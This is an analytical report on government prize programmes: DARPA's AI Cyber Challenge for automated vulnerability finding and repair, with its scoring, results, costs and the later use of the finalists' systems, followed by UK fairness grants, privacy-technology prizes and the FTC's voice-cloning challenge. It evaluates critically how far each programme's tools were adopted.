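DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which Mayhem won in 2016. In it, machines attacked their opponents' programs and defended their own. The programs were custom-made, ran on an operating system called DECREE, and were in binary form, the code that a processor runs. For the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA switched to the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. DARPA also gave the finalists access to commercial language models, which did not exist in 2016.

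Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven went on to the final a year later. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, puts the prize pot at $30.5 million, $1 million more than the prizes listed on DARPA's page. Woeste works for OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews of open-source software. The scored part of the final lasted about 143 hours, during which the teams could not touch their systems. Each system had to run its own cloud computers and divide its budget among 53 challenges.

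The organisers tried to copy what happens in a project on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss code. In one kind of challenge, the systems had 12 hours to check a whole codebase, as if maintainers had just published a new version. In the other, they had six hours to check a change, as if a contributor had just added code. Maintainers also get warnings from automatic scanners, some of them false, so the organisers asked the systems to judge 13 such warnings, five of which were false. The systems also had to link the evidence for a flaw with its repair, because maintainers want a single report on each flaw.

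All of the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each comes with build instructions and harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs into part of the code. The organisers modelled most of the flaws on old ones but planted them by hand, so an AI model could not simply recall the answers from its training data.

| Submission | Points |
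|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a scanner's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three lost value steadily, down to half at the deadline, so a repair submitted six hours into a 12-hour challenge earned 4.5 points. A team that immediately triggered, repaired and correctly linked a flaw earned 12 points, or 16 if a scanner's warning pointed to the same flaw. The organisers then multiplied the score for each challenge by

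1 − (1 − *r*)^4,

where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. At 90% correct, a team lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost 6%, and at 40% it lost 13%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wanted to discourage spam without scaring teams away from new techniques.

A repair counted only if it stopped every known input that triggered the flaw, including those that rival teams had found. In the semifinal, a system could submit a repair only for a flaw it had triggered itself, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. DARPA ran three unscored rehearsals before the final, in which the organisers and the teams found faults that could have ruined it. OpenSSF advised DARPA throughout. On the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), OpenSSF project manager Jeff Diecks recalls urging the organisers for two years to reward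 systems that make maintainers' lives easier.

### How many flaws the finalists found

On the day of the award, DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, give the shares as 77% and 61%. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63. They leave out five of the 53 challenges because the organisers neither supplied a harness for them nor scored them. The seven flaws dropped from the count were probably in those five challenges, although DARPA gave no reason for the correction.

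The systems repaired 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%. DARPA describes that figure as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but they identified 54 and repaired 80% of those. These are combined results for seven systems, and a bank or a hospital would probably run only one. The winner, Team Atlanta, submitted 43 inputs that correctly triggered flaws and 31 correct repairs, and some of those may concern flaws that nobody planted.

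Because the projects were real, the systems also found real flaws, which the sources count differently. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, while it was still informing the maintainers. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the organisers' full database, list 25 distinct flaws in ten projects; the systems also repaired 12 of the flaws. Woeste reports that OpenSSF and OSTIF passed 27 candidate flaws to Ada Logics, a security company, which reproduced all of them.

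A flaw that can be reproduced isn't necessarily a security problem. Some projects had already changed the affected code, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the flaws. Other flaws were of a kind the project doesn't promise to protect against. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for Office documents, warn users to expect any type of exception when it processes a file, so a crash of that kind would not surprise them. Zhang and colleagues list four flaws in that library. So fewer than 27 real flaws mattered to anyone, and perhaps fewer than 18.

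DARPA's reported cost of about $152 per successful task is also hard to interpret. A task could be a triggering input, a repair, a verdict or a linked report. The finalists spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. But the results in Zhang and colleagues' paper add up to only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, or about $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one team, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw. The finalists spent about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired. These figures exclude the millions of dollars that DARPA paid the teams to build their systems.

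### What decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues tested how difficult the 63 planted flaws were by trying standard techniques on them, and each technique worked on about half. An ordinary fuzzer triggered 34. The researchers then gave two fairly simple AI agents an input that triggered each flaw and asked for a repair. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly repaired 33, and MultiRetrieval, a basic agent for security repairs, correctly repaired 31.

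The conditions were much easier than in the final, though. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses that could reach a flaw, gave it 16 processor cores per harness and let it try three times. In the contest, a system might face 50 harnesses in one challenge and had to find a flaw before repairing it. The fuzzer also did far better in C (30 of 40 flaws triggered) than in Java (4 of 23).

The finalists went beyond the standard techniques. Together they triggered 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in recent changes to the code. A language model can read a change, work out what kind of PDF or spreadsheet would reach the faulty line, and write a program that generates such a file. The finalists also repaired 16 flaws that neither simple agent could, but failed on nine that at least one of those agents could repair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied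 only the standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

Reliability decided much of the ranking. Trail of Bits and Theori did well early, but their systems show no activity after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases, respectively. Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. Lacrosse ran out of resources and crashed. Team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for triggering flaws but earned almost nothing for repairs, because a bug stopped its system from submitting them properly. Even Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for every challenge based on Apache POI. Wireshark caused trouble for several systems because its harnesses take up about 20 gigabytes, enough to fill a disk.

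A system that runs unattended for six days is more useful than one that stops after two, so in this respect the contest rewarded something users need. But a bug in the code that submits repairs to the organisers does not matter to a maintainer, who has no use for that code. A buyer who looked only at the ranking would have placed 42-b3yond-6ug sixth out of seven, although its system found flaws in the Linux kernel in 2026.

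| Team | Final score | Repairs judged | Share correct | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
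| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

Each team could have spent $135,000, so the budget did not limit most of them. About half of the 202 repairs in the table were wrong, and most of the wrong ones came from Theori and Fuzzing Brain. Zhang and colleagues trace these to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, perhaps because the systems wrote many repairs in parallel without removing duplicates. Shellphish's repairs were all correct, but there were only 11. Its system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the repair, which may have helped.

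Theori lost 16.3 points under the accuracy rule. Without any penalties, it would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. But the rule was still lenient. According to Carney's slides, only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct. If the organisers had multiplied each team's total by its share of correct submissions, Theori would have scored about 101 points and Shellphish about 129, putting Shellphish in third place. This shows how much the ranking depended on the organisers' view of the burden a wrong repair places on a maintainer, who may be a volunteer and has to read each one. It doesn't show that the wrong team won, because the teams would have behaved differently under a stricter rule.

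### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Automatic checks can confirm that a repaired program still builds, no longer crashes on the known inputs and passes the project's own tests. Claude Code produced repairs that passed all three checks for 53 of the 63 flaws. Two reviewers then read the repairs and found that for 20 of those 53 flaws (37.7%), none of the repairs were correct. MultiRetrieval's repairs passed the checks for 57 flaws, but for 26 of them (45.6%), none were correct.

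Many of the wrong repairs treated only the symptom. When a flaw made a program loop forever, an agent often capped the number of iterations without fixing the faulty exit condition. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but gave edge pixels the wrong colours. Another stopped a crash by deleting a line that freed memory, which caused a memory leak. Running both agents cost about $340 in AI use, but checking their work took two person-weeks.

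A larger review had similar results. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that members of Team Atlanta read 630 AI-written repairs and found that 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Choosing the most promising repair from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system, but some of the chosen repairs were still wrong.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that most finalists produced wrong repairs less often than the two simple agents did. That comparison is shaky because the organisers judged the finalists' repairs by running tests, while people judged the simple agents' repairs by reading them. The organisers had a better test than most maintainers do, because they could draw on triggering inputs from seven teams, but Team Atlanta's 83.8% would probably still fall if somebody read all 37 of its repairs.

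This is the closest the contest came to producing demonstrations tuned to the test, although the systems did not exploit the scoring on purpose. The systems used tests to decide when a repair was finished, and the organisers used tests to decide whether it counted, so both would miss a change in behaviour that no test covered. A maintainer can still use such a system if somebody who knows the code reads each repair before accepting it. That review takes time, so the system saves less time than DARPA's average of 45 minutes to a repair suggests.

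### Public code that few outsiders could run

By March 2026 all seven finalists had published their systems, as the rules required of any team that accepted prize money. But that month *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described the systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams". The researchers had reviewed the code of all seven and found three barriers to outside use.

One barrier was that each team had built its own software for the same tasks, such as coordinating programs, limiting spending on AI models and testing repairs. When a cloud company or an AI provider changes its service, all seven teams have to make the same update. Another was that the teams had written their systems for the contest's cloud, which no longer exists. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. The last barrier was that nobody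 could separate a system's components for reuse. A researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzing with the repair agents of Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, would have had to rebuild one inside the other.

Chin and colleagues belong to Team Atlanta and were presenting their own solution, so they had a reason to stress the problem. Their survey is a little more favourable than the quotation. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had each released a version that runs on a single machine, and Shellphish had published a guide to running its system that way. Trail of Bits was also still maintaining Buttercup, which could run on a laptop. The quotation best fits the other three systems, including the winner.

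OSS-CRS is a framework for running these systems on an ordinary computer. The user writes one file that names the systems to run and sets limits on processors, memory and AI spending for each. Three commands then install the systems, build the project to examine and start the search for bugs. Each system runs in its own sealed container, so a crash in one does not stop the others. All requests to AI models go through a single gateway, which refuses requests from any system that has used up its budget. The systems exchange results through a shared folder. If one team's fuzzer saves an input that triggers a bug there, another team's agent can use it to write a fix.

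Moving the three bug-finding parts of Atlantis into OSS-CRS took a little over eight person-days. The team dropped some components, including one that had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest, and left the core methods almost unchanged. It then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects for up to 24 hours each, using a single machine and at most $50 of AI credits per project. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one more, and not yet responded to the other six.

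Eight days is little work compared with a first prize of $4 million, though the people who ported Atlantis had also built it, and outsiders would have needed longer. DARPA could probably have had seven portable systems in August 2025 if it had withheld part of the prize money until each system ran on a machine of the user's choice. Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar for future contests, a separate track with small budgets for users with one computer. DARPA had set generous budgets so that computing power would not limit what the teams tried. That was reasonable for research, but it left the work of making the systems usable until after the main prizes had been won.

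OpenSSF accepted OSS-CRS as a new project in April 2026. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* quotes Andrew Chin, who leads the work, on another difficulty, the lack of long-term maintenance for the published systems. OpenSSF helps by offering mentoring, regular meetings and contacts with maintainers, but this support does not cover a developer's salary. The effect was visible within weeks. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) from 20 April report that work on running OSS-CRS remotely had stopped because the developers were waiting for the university to set up a cloud account. But the same notes also report that the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems now worked in OSS-CRS, whereas a month earlier only those of Atlantis had.

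OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) from 4 May describe CRSBench, a benchmark for comparing such systems under equal budgets. Team Atlanta made it by combining the contest's challenges with some of its own, so developers can test a new system on some of the final's challenges without waiting for another contest.

### Paying the teams to use their systems

At the final, DARPA and ARPA-H had promised an extra $1.4 million for putting the systems to use. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive describes how teams could earn a share. They proposed open-source packages to examine, and DARPA tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. DARPA capped the awards at $200,000 per finalist and $10,000 per project. When the scheme closed in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, or 59% of the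 $1.4 million.

That comes to exactly $10,000 per flaw. Since the limit was $10,000 per project, DARPA must have either paid several teams for work on the same projects or applied the limit to each flaw. Either way, the scheme resembled a bug bounty. It paid the makers to run their own systems and report what they found, whether or not anyone else adopted the systems. This was useful to the maintainers and gave the teams a reason to keep working for another seven months. The 83 flaws are evidence that the systems work on real software, but not that anyone outside the teams uses them.

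The teams also had to learn how to approach maintainers, many of whom were tired of AI-written reports. Curl, one of the contest's projects, had closed its bug bounty after such reports overwhelmed its reviewers. According to Diecks, some projects found it too aggressive when a team's first contact was a finished repair. The teams' working group at OpenSSF suggested that teams start by opening a report with the evidence and attach the repair for consideration. The maintainers of CUPS, a printing system, welcomed Fuzzing Brain's work, which included new harnesses and repairs.

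Several teams continued this work. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and repaired 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed and another eight confirmed. 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 in and around the Linux kernel and ten elsewhere. Some of these flaws are probably among the 83, so the figures can't be added together.

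Companies that run critical infrastructure, which the contest was meant to protect, have been much slower to respond. Theori turned its work into a commercial product, Xint, and sells security reviews to businesses. But a Theori researcher, Tyler Nighswander, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations. He said some organisations did not understand how such a system would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and some were interested but could not get permission. A better score in the final would not have removed any of these obstacles. DARPA has arranged introductions and briefed industry councils, with mixed success.

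Cybersecurity Dive calls a partnership between Trail of Bits and the US Department of Health and Human Services the biggest success so far. Trail of Bits looks for flaws in medical devices and says the project has led to many repairs. But it had to build an entirely new system, because medical device software usually comes in binary form, without the source code that Buttercup was designed to read. The Cyber Grand Challenge had used binary programs, but DARPA later switched to source code because it wanted to help open-source projects.

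ARPA-H belongs to the same health department, so the clearest case of use came where a sponsor's own department needed the work done. The same was true of Mayhem and the Defense Department. This supports the view that a prize needs a buyer for its results. But the case also weakens the claim that the prize delivered the tool, because the department got the team's experience and a new system. Cybersecurity Dive does not report whether the department pays Trail of Bits or whether anyone there runs the system.

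The other teams also had to change their systems after the contest. The contest had simulated the events of a maintainer's week quite closely, but its reports went to a scoring program instead of a maintainer, so the teams had to make them readable for people. The systems also had to handle projects that were not in the contest's format and look for the flaws that programmers really make.

### Where the systems stood at the end of 2026

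OSS-CRS was still active in December 2026. OpenSSF's *Apply Now* (2026), published on 4 December, invites applications for two traineeships. Each trainee would spend 12 weeks building a new cyber reasoning system on the framework, with Chin as mentor, and the system would have to beat a baseline AI agent. The traineeships also suggest that the project relies on a university group and newcomers for much of its labour.

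It is less clear that security researchers prefer OSS-CRS to the alternatives. One participant had tried hunting for bugs with and without it, and OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) from 13 July list gaps in what it could do. Researchers often look for one kind of bug across many projects, which a plain AI agent can do, but OSS-CRS could not carry knowledge from one project to the next, resume an interrupted search or choose its own targets. These gaps come from the contest, in which the organisers chose the targets and each challenge was separate. General AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos are also competing for the same users.

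In public accounts from 2026, the teams that built the systems mostly run them, and outsiders receive the results. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Fuzzing Brain and 42-b3yond-6ug were clearly still developing their systems, as was Theori if its commercial product counts as the same tool. This evidence comes from the teams and OpenSSF, and it is unclear whether all the improvements reach the public code. There is little sign that Shellphish and Lacrosse themselves did further work on their systems. The transition rate for the seven finalists therefore ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on which outcome is counted.

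| Outcome | Finalists | Transition rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code public on the day of the award | 4 of 7 | 57% | August 2025 |
| Code public | 7 of 7 | 100% | March 2026 |
| Team offers a version or guide for running the system on one machine | 4 of 7 | 57% | March 2026 |
| Bug-finding part works in OSS-CRS | 7 of 7 (1 of 7 a month earlier) | 100% (14%) | April 2026 |
| Makers still develop the system | 4 of 7, or 5 with Theori's product | 57% or 71% | 2026 |
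| Makers have found flaws in real software since the contest, with this system or a successor | 5 of 7 | 71% | 2026 |
| Makers have paying customers for the system or a successor | 1 of 7 (Theori) | 14% | 2026 |
| A named outside organisation relies on a successor | 1 of 7 (Trail of Bits, with the health department) | 14% | 2026 |
| A named outside organisation relies on the contest system itself | None known | 0% | December 2026 |

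## Government challenges for tools that check bias, privacy and cloned voices

The AI Cyber Challenge paid for AI that repairs other software. Governments have spent much less on challenges for tools that check AI itself or protect people from its misuse. The best documented of these challenges is Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025. It gave four projects a total of just over £465,000, about £116,000 each. DARPA's prize money for the AI Cyber Challenge was roughly fifty times that total.

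The programme was a challenge grant, so the teams were paid whatever the result. It received 75 submissions, according to *The Open University among winners of the prestigious AI Fairness Innovation Challenge* on the university's FairAI4EdTech project site, so about 1 in 19 got funding. Expert assessors chose the winners for their potential impact and innovation, according to ACE, but a proposal could score well on both even if no one was waiting to use the tool.

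The main problem was that organisations had trouble applying existing tools. They lacked data on people's sex or ethnicity, did not know which definition of fairness to use, or worried that correcting a bias might itself be illegal. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government body that planned the programme, wrote in its June 2023 call for use cases that large numbers of developer toolkits were already appearing. Two of the four projects nevertheless built another toolkit.

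### A university with a live system

The Open University's project was the closest to real use, because about 2,000 staff were already using its OU Analyse system before the grant. The system predicts how students will do and alerts their tutors. The team used the money to check the system for bias, study how tutors respond to its alerts, and write a framework to help other universities do the same.

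The team chose two measures of fairness. Statistical parity difference compares how often the model makes a given prediction for each group. Equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly identifies the people in each group who have the outcome. The two can conflict. Suppose 30% of disabled students and 20% of other students are going to fail a module, and the model flags exactly those students. It satisfies equal opportunity because it identifies every failing student in both groups, but the statistical parity difference is 10 percentage points. To remove that difference, the university would have to ignore a third of the disabled students who need help, or flag non-disabled students who don't need it. The team therefore advises universities to decide what they value before they choose a measure.

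The team found gender and disability bias in the live system, which varied from module to module. DSIT, the sponsoring department, doesn't report the size of the bias. Tutors in focus groups said they generally trusted the alerts, and the team concluded that training and professional judgement kept them from relying on the predictions uncritically. The team also piloted a dashboard that shows students their own predictions. Students found the data alone insufficient and wanted to be told what to do next.

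The dashboard is probably the project's most useful result, although the grant paid for only part of its development. It won an internal teaching award in 2025, and Open University's *KMi wins OU recognition of Excellence in Teaching Award* credits it with a 31% increase in passing. Some of that increase may be because students who choose to open a study dashboard were already more likely to pass. A trial that gave a random half of students access would show how much of the increase the dashboard caused.

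The framework has moved more slowly. *Towards an Operational Responsible AI Framework for Learning Analytics in Higher Education* (Morales Tirado, Mulholland and Fernandez, 2024) set out an early version about five months after the project began. The framework follows the stages of building software, from gathering requirements to monitoring the finished system, so a university can start at whatever stage it has reached. The team also surveyed the sector and received 28 responses. In 2025 the team announced that the final version was under review and would appear soon, according to FairAI4EdTech's *Responsible AI Framework for Learning Analytics in Higher Education*. In August 2026, FairAI4EdTech's *Outcomes* still listed a proposal numbered 0.1. No other university is known to have adopted the framework.

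### A fairness log for a financial model

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, tested FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use such ratings to decide where to put money, so a model that misclassifies news from poorer countries could steer investment away from those countries.

*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) describes how the team first had a language model write thousands of financial statements about particular countries, then ran a test on real Indian financial news, with 8,987 items in each of three categories. FinBERT classified 57% of the news items correctly, compared with 88% in its developers' own tests and 33% expected from guessing. Yet three standard fairness measures showed no significant difference between the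 Global North and the Global South.

An investor in India would care more about the 31-point drop than about the fairness measures. With almost 27,000 items, the drop can't be due to chance. But the Indian dataset may have different standards for what counts as positive, so the drop doesn't prove that the model is worse at Indian news.

One example shows why the team called this a problem of reliability. FinBERT rated a report that car registrations had collapsed by 97% as positive, with 100% confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" did not change the rating, but deleting a sentence that mentioned 1.68 million new cars turned it negative. Anyone who noticed this weakness could use large numbers to get bad news rated as positive. DSIT's report says all four projects detected some bias, which is a generous reading of the FinBERT results.

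This work produced a tool called FAID. It keeps four logs, covering the experiment, the model, the data and the risks, and helps developers turn them into reports for colleagues and the public. FAID mostly organises evidence that other software produces. The team used Fairlearn, an established open-source library, for the fairness measures. FAID is therefore more useful to a compliance officer who has to show what a company tested than to an engineer looking for bias.

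Sabuncuoglu and colleagues evaluated their approach by walking through the FinBERT case themselves and checking each step against a set of principles. This can show that a procedure is confusing, but not whether a bank's staff would keep the logs up to date after the researchers left. In DSIT's report, the team says it has started to see "early uptake" but doesn't name a user.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Proactive Monitoring of AI Fairness* states that the project's public code repository "has been archived and is no longer maintained". It directs readers to the institute's platform for writing assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets a goal such as safety or fairness. The archived repository is mainly an overview. FAID's own code is in a separate repository on a developer's personal account, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. The assurance platform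 predates the institute's paper on FAID, and the ideas may survive there even if nobody uses FAID itself.

### Eight nearly identical CVs

Coefficient Systems, a small data science company, and Bays Consulting jointly received £100,000 to study software that screens job applications. They had a language model write eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs, and gave the CVs names that suggested different sexes and ethnic groups. They then had nine language models each rank the eight CVs 200 times for each job, for a total of 7,200 rankings.

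The preferences depended on the job. One model favoured black candidates and women for a human resources post, but Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineering post. An average over jobs can hide this. If a model picks women 60% of the time for one job and 40% for another, the ratios of women to men are 1.5 and 0.67, and their average is 1.08, which looks almost fair.

Chance can also make an unbiased model look biased. Eight CVs are enough for one man and one woman from each of four ethnic groups. If a model had no preference, each CV would come first in about 25 of the 200 rankings, but luck would typically give the most successful CV about 32 first places and the least successful about 18, a ratio of 0.56. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. An unbiased model would usually fail if a tester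 compared the best and worst of the eight groups. If the tester compared only men with women, the model would still fail about one time in ten.

Fairground, the toolkit that Coefficient built, deals with part of this problem by marking which differences are statistically significant. An employer loads a table of applicants and decisions, and the software calculates how often each group was selected, the gaps between groups and the four-fifths ratio. The employer doesn't need to inspect the screening software itself, which is valuable because the companies found in their own market study that many commercial products can't be inspected. However, the employer does need to know each applicant's sex and ethnicity, which is one of the obstacles the programme set out to remove. Testing with invented CVs avoids that obstacle, but it only shows how a model treats names, and real applicants differ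 in other ways too.

In June 2026, the toolkit's *fairground* page on PyPI, the main public site for Python software, listed version 0.0.0a11, an alpha, or early test, version. Anyone can download the package, but its publication record lists the source repository as private, so outsiders can't see which faults users have reported or how quickly Coefficient fixes them. DSIT reported in December 2025 that the companies intended to turn Fairground into a paid online service with monitoring and auditing. That would give them a reason to maintain it, but it is not known whether the service has launched or has any customers.

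### A model that learned from incomplete records

King's College London worked on Foresight, a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest in patients on general wards. The team tested it on over 10,000 patient records and found it did worse for people with short records, such as younger patients and emergency admissions. It relied heavily on coded diagnoses and gave little weight to laboratory results and vital signs. It had also learned from hospital data in which staff were less likely to recognise cardiac arrest in women.

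The team responded with a new model design called METHOD. It changes how the model handles long and short histories, then adds clinical guidelines as a network of linked facts to counteract what the model learned from biased records. A hospital could use this less biased predictor in place of its current one, but it is not a tool for checking other models.

Qian and Ibrahim (2025), in *METHOD*, tested the design on MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records. The model predicted an organ failure score from 0 to 24, with an average error of about 2.16 points at the best of several training lengths, compared with about 2.26 for an earlier model, ETHOS. The improvement is small, and the two figures may come from different versions of the database. METHOD's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers varied how much of a patient's history it received. This is encouraging for patients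 with short records, but a chronically ill patient's shortened record differs from the complete record of a healthy 30-year-old who has just arrived by ambulance.

The paper does not test METHOD on cardiac arrest or compare its errors for women and men, and it leaves trials with real patients to future work. The evidence on bias comes from a workshop in which clinicians agreed with the improved model on about 90% of test cases. This is weak evidence because, if clinicians tend to miss cardiac arrest in women, they will agree with a model that misses it too. And if only 1 test case in 10 had been a cardiac arrest, a model that never predicted one would have been right 90% of the time. A better test would compare the model's predictions with patients' later outcomes, separately for women and men. Whether any hospital uses METHOD is unknown.

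### How long fairness tools usually last

None of the four projects has a known outside user who relies on its tool. To judge whether the programme is at fault, we need to know how fairness tools usually fare. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, examined 61 of them on GitHub. They classed 32% as active, 63% as inactive and 5% as archived, and 53% became inactive within three years. Industry produced 43% of the tools and universities 40%. The most stable projects came from companies and other organisations outside universities.

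These figures are rough. A statistical model trained on 1,003 other projects classified the tools, and it can't distinguish an abandoned tool from a finished one. The search also covered only the top ten results for each keyword, which probably favoured well-known tools, so the typical fairness tool may do even worse.

The British results are unremarkable against that background. FAID and Fairground are the only checking software among the four projects. If each independently had a 53% chance of going inactive within three years, there would be a 28% chance of both doing so, even if the programme were well designed. Two tools are far too few to show whether challenge grants do better or worse than ordinary research funding.

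Coefficient's tool compares less favorably with established ones. Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 already calculated many of the same measures, and Mim and colleagues found steady interest in both. A sponsor that wanted more employers to test their software might have achieved more by paying for a recruitment module in one of these libraries, which already had users and maintainers. The module would also have survived if Coefficient had lost interest. But Coefficient might not have applied for money to improve somebody else's product.

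The Open University's experience somewhat supports the view that a tool needs a buyer. The university had a service to run for thousands of staff and students, so it had a reason to keep working on the dashboard after the grant ended. However, it would have had much the same reason without a competition.

### What the regulators learned

The teams received advice throughout from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. That advice may stay useful for longer than the software, because it applies to any company with the same problem.

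Developers often assume that they may not use sensitive data, such as information about ethnicity or disability, so they never check whether their systems treat those groups fairly. The Information Commissioner's Office says that the law sets an extra condition for using such data, but that developers shouldn't avoid data essential to their purpose because of it. It discussed with the Open University how to limit what each staff member can see. A tutor and an administrator need different information, and students may be more willing to disclose a disability if they know who will see it.

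The equality regulator asked the teams to consider first whether they needed AI at all. Collecting sensitive data for an AI system is harder to justify if a simpler method would work. The regulator also pressed every team to explain its system to people without technical training. DSIT warns that a court might regard corrections that deliberately favour a disadvantaged group as unlawful positive discrimination. A developer who downloads a standard bias-correction tool, perhaps one written for American law, could run into this problem.

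The organisers had wanted the regulators to use what they learned in their own guidance. In DSIT's December 2025 report, both regulators say that AI remains a priority, but neither names any guidance that changed because of the programme. If such guidance exists, it could easily be worth more than £465,000, because thousands of employers will never install Fairground but many of them will read what the regulator says about CV screening.

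### Privacy prizes with an attack stage

The organisers said that the Fairness Innovation Challenge would build on their experience with two earlier inducement prizes for privacy-enhancing technologies, methods that let organisations learn from data without exposing it. Britain and the United States ran those contests in parallel in 2022 and 2023, with a combined prize pool of about $1.6 million.

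Entrants could choose between two tasks. In one, the software had to spot suspicious payments using a payment network's records of transfers and banks' records of accounts, without either side handing over its data. In the other, it had to use records split between several places to predict who would catch an infectious disease. Both tasks used artificial data. Most approaches built on federated learning, in which each organisation trains a model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal something about the people in the records, so teams added encryption or random noise.

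The contests had three stages. Teams submitted a paper, then built working software, and then other teams attacked the software to try to extract private information. The US contest also awarded prizes to the attackers. Attacks test privacy better than a score on hidden data does, because a privacy leak matters only if somebody can find and exploit it. But an entry that survives a few weeks of attacks may still be vulnerable to a method invented a year later.

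In March 2023, Scarlet Pets, a team from Rutgers University, won the US first prize in the financial crime category, and Puffle, from Carnegie Mellon University, won in the disease category. Puffle published its code. It is not known whether a bank or health agency has since used any of the winning systems. Adoption would be unusually hard because a bank can't install such a system alone. The payment network and the other banks have to run compatible software, and all their lawyers have to agree that the shared model changes don't count as personal data. A sponsor could make adoption more likely by first recruiting a group of banks and letting them write the technical requirements.

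### Ideas for stopping cloned voices

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced its Voice Cloning Challenge in November 2023. Criminals had begun to use cloned voices in phone scams, for example to convince parents that their child needed money. The judges considered whether an idea was practical, whether it put the burden on companies instead of consumers, and whether it would still work as cloning improved. These criteria are sensible and cover two things that Facebook's deepfake contest left out. But the judges assessed written descriptions, with an optional video, and didn't test the entries on a common set of calls, so the award is little evidence of how often any of the tools is wrong.

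In April 2024 three winners shared $35,000:

- AI Detect, from the company OmniSpeech, uses AI to tell synthetic voices from real ones.
- DeFake, from Ning Zhang at Washington University in St. Louis, adds tiny distortions to a recording so that cloning software makes a poor copy of the voice.
- OriginStory, from a team at Arizona State University, uses sensors in a microphone to confirm that a living person is speaking, and then marks the recording as genuine.

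The commission also recognised Pindrop, a larger company, without giving it money. Pindrop already sold fraud detection to call centres, and its entry checks live calls in two-second segments.

Each design faces a different obstacle to use. AI Detect has to keep up with new voice generators. DeFake protects only recordings that someone treats before publishing them, so it can't help a person whose voice is already widely available online. OriginStory depends on manufacturers to put new sensors into phones and headsets. None of the three winners could keep working on these problems for long with a share of $35,000, and the commission had no phone network on which to install the tools. Pindrop needed neither the prize nor a new customer to stay in business, so its success would be weak evidence of what the contest achieved.

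### A missing contest and a new fund

Congress ordered a competition on detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. It should have fitted the third position well, because it could have ended in a contract. It is unknown whether the Pentagon held the competition before its authority to do so expired in 2025.

In September 2025 the British government announced its next attempt, the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund's budget is more than twenty times that of the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and the government planned to open it to applications in spring 2026. What the fund has supported since then is also unknown. It could avoid the main weakness of the earlier programme by asking each applicant to name an organisation that would use the tool, and by reserving part of each grant for a year of maintenance.

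In the table, "unknown" means there is no clear evidence either way. A company may well use one of these tools without announcing it.

| Programme | Form of funding | Money | Tool | Released | Maintained | Deployed outside its makers | Date checked or last known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Challenge grant | Part of £465,000 | Open University framework | Draft 0.1 | Final version still pending | Unknown | August 2026 |
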